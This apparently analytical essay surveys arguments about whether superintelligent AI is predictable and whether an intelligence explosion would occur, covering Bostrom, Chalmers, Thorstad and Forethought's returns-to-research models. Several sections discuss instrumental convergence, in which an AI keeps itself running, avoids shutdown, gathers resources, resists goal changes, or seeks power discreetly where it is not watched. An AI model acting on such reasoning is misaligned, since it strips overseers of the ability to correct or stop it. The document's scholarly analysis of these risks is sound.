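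The physicist Michael Nielsen considered an event at least partly predictable if we have reason to give its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified giving that outcome a very high probability. By this standard, ruling out some futures counts as prediction, and physics rules out many. Under special relativity, a machine that could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, so Nielsen thought it very likely that no machine will ever do either.

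Researchers can find such limits without discovering new physics. In 1982, two groups used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Yampolskiy quotes a similar claim about chemistry, that no amount of intelligence should let a machine make gold from lead if it has only non-radioactive reagents.

These exclusions are probably the most secure predictions anyone can make about a superintelligence, but they leave open most of what people want to know. Relativity is compatible with both human flourishing and human extinction. Nielsen conceded that the physical constraints were "arguably not so interesting", and was unsure how much anyone could say about future political and economic institutions. He also doubted that superintelligent machines would take over every area where people care about being in charge. The machines might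 prefer a niche that people do not occupy, which would leave human life as predictable as before.

The economist Robin Hanson disputed Vinge's claim that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. In Hanson's view, goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly. Since people can, and groups of people understand things that no single member does, they could probably grasp the general nature of minds far more capable than their own. Hanson expected the view of the future to fade into a "fog of possibilities" rather than stop at a wall. However, his argument supports the claim that people could understand such minds more than the claim that they could predict them. Good's programmers, for example, could follow the mirror-image proof, although they would not have thought of it.

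Vinge's reply was compatible with all of these forecasts. In *Singularity* (1998), which Hanson forwarded to a mailing list, Vinge claimed only that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he liked speculation about the post-human world.

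### Predicting means without knowing ends

The track hypothesis is little help to someone who does not know the machine's values. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, argued that some predictions are still possible because agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. For example, a machine that is switched off can neither cure diseases nor make paperclips, so staying switched on serves both goals. Other commonly proposed intermediate goals are gaining resources and information, improving one's own thinking, and preventing changes to one's final goals. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that Bostrom recommends humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about its means.

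The same reasoning can work in reverse. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital in which people discover a giant alien machine. If they found superconducting cables in it, they could guess that the cables were meant to carry power efficiently, even without knowing what the power was for.

Convergence requires a machine to have goals in the outside world and to choose its actions because they serve those goals, which is not true of every AI system. The machine must also recognise that survival or resources would help, and its goals must be broad. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a machine whose only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee. Survival is useful to that machine only until the coffee arrives. A machine with a goal that spans the world and many decades would have reasons to protect itself on the same scale.

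The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much an observer can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. He represents the agent's goals by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, and assumes that the agent always maximises its expected utility. He models the observer's ignorance by drawing the utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another. Under his simplest definition of power, an agent has more power in position A than in position B if it can bring about everything from A that it could from B, and something more.

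Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first lets it choose between outcomes A and B, and the second lets it choose between A, B and C. The agent never values two outcomes equally, and to an observer who knows nothing about its goals, each outcome has a 1/3 chance of being its favourite. If the favourite is C, the agent takes the second door. Otherwise the doors are equally good, and if the agent then picks one at random, it takes the second door half the time. The probability that it takes the second door is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Survival roughly fits this pattern. A machine that is off does nothing, and a machine that is on can also do nothing if that serves its goals, so staying on can only add options.

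Tarsney also shows where this kind of prediction fails. Most real choices open some options and close others, so it may be impossible to tell which choice brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes. It can rule out one outcome of its choice, which leaves the other three equally likely, or it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes the rest equally will rule out the bad one, because the other choice would leave a 1/6 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome will raise its probability to 1/2, because ruling out a different outcome would give it only a 1/3 chance. An observer who does not know which sort of agent is more common cannot predict the choice.

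The problem mostly disappears for an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. The convergence argument therefore predicts most in a world that one superintelligence could dominate, and least in one where many powerful agents limit one another's power. Bostrom's argument from economic rationality applies only in the second world, so the two arguments complement each other, though neither predicts much detail.

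Thorstad's more basic objection is that agents do not pursue everything that would help them. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Showing that power is useful for most goals therefore does not show that most agents will pursue it, let alone how far they will go to get it.

Thorstad applies this to the best-known mathematical result in the field. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2019) studied simplified environments in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They proved that for most ways of distributing the rewards, the best policy keeps options open and, in particular, avoids shutdown, a state that the agent can never leave. "Most" here means that if you take any set of rewards and rearrange them among the states in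 every possible way, at least as many arrangements favour staying on as shutting down.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can only count sheep forever. If Dreamland is big enough, the same method of counting states implies that most agents would choose to go there. Designers could then make machines harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and ignore their number, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, in the original environment as well.

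The disagreement is about how ignorant designers really are. Nobody draws a real machine's goals at random, and Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of future AI systems will be anything like random. Thorstad expects training on broad data to prevent the worst goals. As part of his evidence, he told an OpenAI chatbot to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but a written answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of how a system would act if it could carry out such a plan.

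Convergence is still a reasonable default assumption. An observer who knows nothing about a capable agent's goals should lean towards expecting it to protect itself and gather resources, and revise that expectation on learning more. An article from IEET, a technology-ethics institute, claims only that convergence makes superintelligent behaviour "slightly more predictable", which seems about right.

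### Forecasting at a coarser scale

Physicists can often predict how a system will behave as a whole without being able to predict its parts. An office contains about 10^25 air molecules, according to *Prediction* (2010), and each follows a chaotic path that nobody could forecast beyond a few collisions. The temperature of the room an hour from now is still easy to predict.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how often the same is possible for cellular automata, including Wolfram's irreducible ones. They used the 256 simplest kinds, in which each cell in a row is black or white and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and searched for a rule that would predict the block values directly. The match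 had to be exact, so running the original automaton and then summarising the result had to give the same answer as summarising the starting row and then running the new rule.

Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which any black region that touches white shrinks at a constant rate. This description omits the fine detail, but an observer can easily use it to predict what will happen to every large black region.

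The two physicists found a coarser description for 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether the other 16 lack one or whether finding it would take more computing power. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they argue that almost every cellular automaton has such a description at a large enough scale.

However, a coarse description can be exact but useless. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. The fully predictable description they found for it tracks one pattern of five cells, which the rule never produces, so the only forecast is that the pattern will be absent after the first step. They acknowledged that this was trivial.

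The result probably does not carry over to minds. The two physicists limited their conclusion to systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules, whereas a neural network depends on billions of different learned numbers. Averages work for air because the irregular movements of the molecules largely cancel out. In a mind, a small detail can have large effects, as when one overheard remark gives a scientist the idea for a decade of work. Unlike air, a superintelligence could also learn of a prediction about it and might have reasons to make it false.

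People already describe minds coarsely, by what those minds are trying to do. You can predict that a punctual colleague will be at the nine o'clock meeting without knowing which streets she will take. Vingean uncertainty includes the same kind of confidence. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) takes the work on cellular automata to show that a predictive theory may depend simply on finding the right level of description. For a superintelligence, that level is probably its goals. But nobody has an instrument that measures goals the way a thermometer measures the temperature of a room.

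### What a superintelligence could not foresee

A superintelligence would also have to act in a world it could not fully predict. If no intellect can forecast certain events, people can rule out any plan that depends on forecasting them.

AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates this with an idealised pinball table with no friction or slope. The ball bounces between three round disks of radius R, with a gap of at least L between any two. If the ball's path is off by a small sideways distance d, it hits the disk where the surface is angled differently by at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle, so the ball is off by at least 2(L/R)d after crossing the gap. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

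An initial error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows after 12 bounces to 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or about 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Aiming more finely does not help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that the more exactly you fix the ball's position, the less exactly you can fix its velocity. Even a perfect intellect with perfect equipment could therefore predict fewer than 12 bounces. With a launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, a million times the width of an atom, you can already predict about three.

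In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist Curry Guinn (2020) found the same pattern in other chaotic systems. In one, each number in a sequence comes from squaring the previous number and then subtracting 1.9. With an initial error of 10^-10, forecasts stayed roughly right for 49 steps. A measurement a million times more accurate extended this to 74 steps. In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another by gravity, improving the measurement by a factor of 10^25 made the forecast last only 5.6 times as long. Guinn also cites research suggesting that nobody will ever forecast local weather more than about 15 or 16 days ahead.

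Guinn goes too far in concluding that superintelligent machines may predict and plan only marginally better than people. As AI Impacts points out, professional pinball players cannot predict chaotic bounces, but they beat beginners by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. They catch it with the flippers and send it up ramps that reliably return it. People who cannot forecast next year's storms can still build a roof. A superintelligence could do much more to avoid or guard against what it cannot predict, and inventing a better roof requires no long-range forecast.

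Guinn's other evidence comes from chess. Guinn let the program Stockfish choose moves in 100 mid-game positions, repeatedly doubling the size of its search. Once the search exceeded about half a million positions, each doubling changed the chosen move only about 5% of the time. But this measures how much Stockfish gains from searching further with the same method, and Guinn reports that AlphaZero, which used a neural network, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. Guinn also accepts that small advantages can matter a great deal, since a player who finds a better move than the opponent 5% of the time, and never a worse one, wins 60 to 70% of games.

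Chaos therefore limits a superintelligence's power less than Guinn suggests, but it also makes the machine's own actions harder to predict. If a machine sends relief supplies after storms, neither it nor anyone else can predict in March where it will send them in September. Because its designers know what the machine is for, they can predict that the supplies will go where the storms hit, but nothing more specific.

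### From actions to goals

Confidence that a superintelligence will achieve its goals is reassuring only to people who know what those goals are. Similarly, a patient doesn't need to foresee every cut if she knows that an excellent surgeon wants to save her, but if she suspects that he wants to harm her, his skill makes matters worse. Instrumental convergence allows some predictions without knowledge of the machine's goals, but they are that it will tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, which is hardly reassuring by itself.

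The dispute about predictability thus becomes one about whether designers can know a machine's goals. In 1998 Bostrom largely assumed that they would, barring a serious mistake. Thorstad is also fairly optimistic, but grants that goals may be hard to detect in complex systems, and that a machine trying to disempower people would be unlikely to reveal its plans. Watching its behaviour and penalising every attempt to gain power may not solve this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that such training could inadvertently reward a system for seeking power discreetly, or only where nobody is watching closely.

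## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's short argument for an intelligence explosion does not specify how much better each machine would be than the last, and most of the later debate is about that. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the missing premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where the argument fails.

### The argument premise by premise

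Chalmers calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
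4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater, because if people cannot design anything smarter than themselves, premise 2 is false. Without this restriction, the conclusion would be the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

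"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. These generous limits make the premises easier to defend but the conclusion much weaker than Vinge's hard takeoff.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its intelligent behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, after two commentators pointed out that intelligence might evolve extremely rarely. Any intelligent species would see that evolution had succeeded in its own case, however rare that was, so our existence is weak evidence that the task is easy.

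The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't easily improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because making the copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the original brain. By contrast, developers can improve a machine learning system by changing its learning algorithm or training it for longer. Since they now build their most capable systems this way, the premise seems likely to be true.

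The third premise uses Good's idea. Suppose people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and call the difference δ. If that machine can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, the gains eventually add up to AI++. This argument requires the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

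Much depends on this thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even infinitely many generations raise it by only about 21% in total.

Chalmers considers such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind, but finds the thesis somewhat plausible. He argues that Turing's ability to design things exceeded an average person's by a fairly small amount, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. This example shows only that a small difference between designers can make a large difference to what they produce. A computer of Turing's day was not a better designer than Turing, and the thesis has to hold for designers who design other designers, many times in a row.

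The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument defines each step as an increase of at least δ, so smaller steps do not count. His logic is sound, but whether machines could keep taking steps that large is an open question. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument may largely depend on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

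A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of the argument. Suppose we teach someone to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, this "superteacher" could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that the proportionality thesis probably fails here, because a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better, and because human brains can only learn so much. Machines can have larger brains, which removes the second reason but not the first.

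Whether the proportionality thesis holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If some measure doubles with every generation, its logarithm rises by the same fixed amount each time, which is a smaller and smaller percentage, so the same machines would satisfy the thesis on one scale and violate it on the other. Chalmers therefore limits the argument to scales that roughly match ordinary judgments of intelligence. He also shows that the argument works without a single quantity called intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, amplifies itself and is linked to other abilities that people care about. The link can be indirect, since a program that can't do chemistry might still write one that can.

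Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that someone who could continue the process will choose not to. Governments might forbid the research, or an AI+ might conclude that building a smarter successor would be against its interests. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because that would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

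### Designers that keep getting faster

Machines could also greatly speed up research by thinking faster, even if they never became much cleverer. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level machines take over that work. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, speed would become infinite after four years.

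Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces it to Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff was an American researcher who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. His own version depends on the number of artificial researchers as well as the price of computing, and he expressed it in two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

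Here c is the size of the computer-science community, including its machines, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on new machines. Both c and x start at 1. In the first equation, the community grows faster as computing gets cheaper, and in the second, the price of computing falls faster as the community grows. Solomonoff set A at 0.173, which means that computing power per dollar would double every four years if the community stayed at its starting size.

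If R is 0.1, enough to buy a tenth of a human-sized community each year at the initial prices, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. With ten times the money, this takes less than five years, and with a tenth of the money, it takes about 21. Any positive amount of spending eventually makes c infinite.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because he wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down. He claimed only that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also identified the weakest assumption, that the cost of computing keeps falling exponentially. It had done so only because engineers kept replacing one technology with another, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. His equations also assume that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the pace of improvement, which leaves out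 the possibility that discoveries get harder to make as more are made.

### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts that difficulty into the formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom's formula says that the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom called the formula qualitative because nobody had agreed on units for its terms, but it separates two reasons to expect an explosion, since rapid growth could come from rising optimization power or low recalcitrance.

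First, the effort put into improving the system would grow. A system that reached human level would attract money and researchers. At some later point, which Bostrom calls the crossover, the system would contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. After that, any gain in its ability would also increase the effort going into the next gain.

The other reason is that recalcitrance might be low around human level. Bostrom imagined a machine that understands text like a ten-year-old but reads millions of pages a day. Within weeks it could absorb the Library of Congress and know more than any human. Developers have already used up most of this potential gain, because they train language models on enormous amounts of text long before the models match people at everything. Bostrom also argued that once human-level software exists, there may already be enough computers to run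 huge numbers of copies, and this argument has held up better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a leading system could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards.

Growth after the crossover depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose that a machine does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power equals its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel out and growth is only linear. The philosopher Toby Ord describes how growth in such equations depends on the power to which the feedback term is raised. A power of 0 gives linear growth, ½ gives quadratic growth and 1 gives exponential growth. With any power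 above 1, the solution reaches infinity in a finite time.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is of this last kind. Before the machine can help, people supply a constant effort c, and the system's capability doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as capability rises, in proportion to 1/I. Bostrom assumes that it keeps falling in this way once the machine adds its own effort:

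dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover, I equals c, so the total effort is twice what people alone supply. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and the two after that take about 4.7 and 2.7 months. In the equation, capability becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover. Less than a day before that, it is only about a thousand times its crossover level, so nearly all of the growth happens in the final hours, when physical limits would make the equation useless.

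The assumption that effort had been constant is also doubtful. The 18-month doubling roughly matches the historical pace of hardware and software combined, and the workforce behind that progress was growing. Forethought notes that employment in computer programming in the United States rose about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, so some of the apparent fall in recalcitrance was due to extra effort. This may not matter much for hardware, since Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of computing halves about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. For software, one has to measure the effort and the results together.

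Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff seemed more likely than a slow one, though he did not rule out a slow one. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, he defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days.

### Returns to research

Economists who study growth have a standard equation for the relation between research effort and results. Applied to AI software, it is

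growth rate of A = L^λ × A^(−β),

leaving out a constant that sets the units of time. A is the efficiency of the software. It doubles when the same computers can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI system, which gives it a clearer unit than intelligence. L is the amount of research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers getting in one another's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued that artificial researchers would instead help one another, because the parts of one large machine would share ideas so well that n times the processing capacity would yield much more than n times the science. The exponent β (beta) accounts for improvements getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency reduces the growth rate that the same workforce can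 achieve by about 29%.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. If a growing workforce keeps software improving at a steady exponential rate, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data, before AI does any of the research.

Suppose AI systems take over all the research while hardware stays the same. Doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers, so L = A, and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

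Forethought illustrates the tipping point with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take three papers and then four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Discoveries get harder in both cases, but in the second the number of AI systems grows faster than the number of papers needed. The tipping point is where each doubling of efficiency takes twice as many papers as the one before.

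An illustrative example shows how gradual an intelligence explosion can be. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.933, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the infinite series adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.933) months, or about 7.5 years. The first ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take 3.7 years, compared with five years at a constant pace. The next ten take less than two years.

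If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The first ten doublings then take seven years and the next ten take fourteen. The two cases would be hard to tell apart for the first year or two, because their doubling times would differ by only a few weeks.

So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is. An intelligence explosion can take years, and progress that is slowing down can still be very rapid. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year.

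### How large r might be

The best direct evidence on r comes from image recognition. The research group Epoch compared growth in the number of researchers with the fall in the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. Forethought reports that Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a likely range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

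Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the figure of 1.4 and adjusts it to fit a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware:

| Consideration | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after the main training | 4 |
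| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware, with its own easy discoveries | 1.7 |
| Software will be closer to its limits by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a measurement of r, and several of the others rest largely on judgment. The second row doubles the estimate because small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Without that doubling, the final estimate would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down.

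To reflect uncertainty about r, Forethought assumes it lies between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either side of the central estimate of 1.2, and is distributed uniformly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of this distribution lies above 1, which gives the estimate of a roughly 60% chance of acceleration. That estimate is only as reliable as the assumed range. If the central estimate were 0.6 with the same spread, the chance would be about 27%.

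The other important quantity is the jump in speed when automation begins. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. When five AI researchers estimated the overall effect, their answers implied that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When they estimated the sources of the speed-up separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple economic model gives 15. Forethought chose a deliberately cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. This caution seems wise, since the same five people gave such different answers to two versions of one question.

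In the simulations, r also falls with every doubling and reaches zero when software can improve no further. Forethought places that limit 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the first fully automated researchers. Part of that distance comes from a comparison with the brain, which learns over a lifetime using perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation Forethought assumes for training such a system. The rest is an estimate of how far machines could surpass the brain's efficiency, which Forethought admits involves a lot of guesswork.

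Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress, at the recent overall pace, into one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress ten years or more. These figures depend less on an explosion than one might expect. Forethought assumes that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. A sixfold jump in the speed of software progress would achieve that in a year without any further acceleration, and the assumed range implies about a 60% chance of a jump at least that large.

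With the median values, the feedback loop itself adds little. Forethought's model includes a further exponent that weakens the feedback, to account for the share of progress that comes from labour rather than experiments. Each doubling takes at most about 3% less time than the last, and progress starts to slow once software is a sixth of the way to its limits, counted in doublings. A dramatic explosion requires r to start well above 1 and the limits to be distant.

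Training a new system can take months, but Forethought argues that this need not prevent rapid improvement, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, they could train a system in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making it more capable. Including this trade-off in the simulations barely changed the results.

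The model may exaggerate the initial jump, because less capable AI systems will probably have made the easiest discoveries already. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 32% in a version where automation increases gradually over five years, but Forethought also used more favourable values of r and more distant limits in that version. Holding hardware constant, however, is conservative, since companies would presumably keep buying chips. Skeptics most dispute the assumption that abundant labour can make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

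Forethought puts little faith in the exact numbers, but concludes more generally that over a year, AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been and might be more than ten times as fast, though not thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. This is slower than the transitions of days or weeks that Bostrom found plausible. It would still be fast by recent standards, since it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to the first ChatGPT. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that larger jumps from one model to the next would prevent society from learning from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

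## The argument that self-improvement would slow down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the fullest philosophical attack on the intelligence explosion, Thorstad (2024) grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may reach the human level. He disputes the claim that a long period of accelerating growth would then make machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

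Ordinary exponential growth would often be too slow for an intelligence explosion. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes 20. Most models of an explosion therefore require the percentage rate to keep rising, as it does in Bostrom's equation. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that the rate would keep rising: such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, ideas get harder to find, bottlenecks slow growth, physical limits stop it, and intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.

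### How much evidence the claim needs

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone offers evidence for it. Sustained accelerating growth is rare, so he thinks its defenders must do more than show that it is possible or fits a few suggestive facts. In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, one reader asks what evidence would satisfy Thorstad, short of an actual explosion. Estimates of r, the returns to research, seem to be the right kind of evidence. Thorstad criticizes Chalmers and Bostrom rather than those estimates.

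The burden also depends on how much one claims. A defender of Thorstad's paper in the same comments distinguishes accelerated growth, which has jumped to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. Much of what Forethought forecasts is accelerated growth, since most of the speed-up in its median case comes from the initial jump when AI takes over research. Thorstad's argument has little bearing on that part of the forecast.

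Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, make this their main reply. They argue that a weak version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Similarly, the abstract of *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but treats it as a credible prospect that self-improvement will quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

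The computer scientist Toby Walsh had earlier taken a position close to Thorstad's, accepting that machines may surpass people but doubting that runaway growth would follow. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists the common objection that treating the human level as a critical threshold is self-centred. But people currently do the research, so there is a practical reason to place a threshold at the point where machines can replace them. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) examined Walsh's six arguments and came to similar conclusions, though he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

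### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Each billion dollars of drug research in the United States, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

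Thorstad's most relevant example is the computer chip. Engineers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but by the end, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen times as much research effort as it had at the beginning. Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would face the same decline in productivity. They might cope better with the growing amount a researcher has to know, but the easy discoveries would already have been made.

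This is good evidence that β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is above zero. It doesn't show that r is below 1, and the chip example suggests the opposite. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or about 21 times in those 43 years, while effort grew eighteenfold, or about four doublings. That is about five doublings of transistors for each doubling of effort. If effort grew at a steady rate, r was about 5. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, progress would have accelerated despite falling productivity.

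There are two reasons not to make too much of this. Chips do not design and build their successors, and even if AI systems did the designing, somebody would still have to build the factories. And r for chips is weak evidence about r for AI software, where the estimates are lower and much less certain. Still, the eighteenfold fall is weaker evidence for a slowdown than skeptics often claim.

Another commenter on Harris's summary argues that standard models of economic growth predict ever faster growth if machines can do most work and output can pay for more machines, even though the models assume that ideas get harder to find. The paper's defender replies that Thorstad presents diminishing returns as one of five obstacles, without calling them decisive, and wants an argument strong enough to overcome all five.

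Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made an earlier version of this argument in *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. They argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more, an effect they called the complexity brake. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports that they compared the problem to simulating a bird's flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough, because one also has to know how the parts work together. For the same reason, a complete map of the brain's connections would not be enough to simulate the brain.

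Allen and Greaves argued against Kurzweil's date of 2045. They said human-level software requires a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch, and they expected none of these by then. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning in steps and finds little support for it.

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only an essay from 2001 and ignored the book's arguments. His answer on complexity rests on the genome. He had estimated in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that the design of the brain fits into 30 to 100 million bytes of genetic information, less than many computer programs take up. This limits the complexity of the instructions for growing a brain, but it does not put the same limit on the finished brain. A finished brain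 also contains years of learning, and a short set of rules can produce behaviour that nobody can trace, as Wolfram's cellular automata do.

Developers mostly avoided the complexity brake. They built very capable systems from scratch by training large networks, without understanding the brain or much of what goes on inside the networks. The brake is a claim about understanding, and AI progress has needed less understanding than either Allen or Kurzweil supposed.

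### S-curves and physical limits

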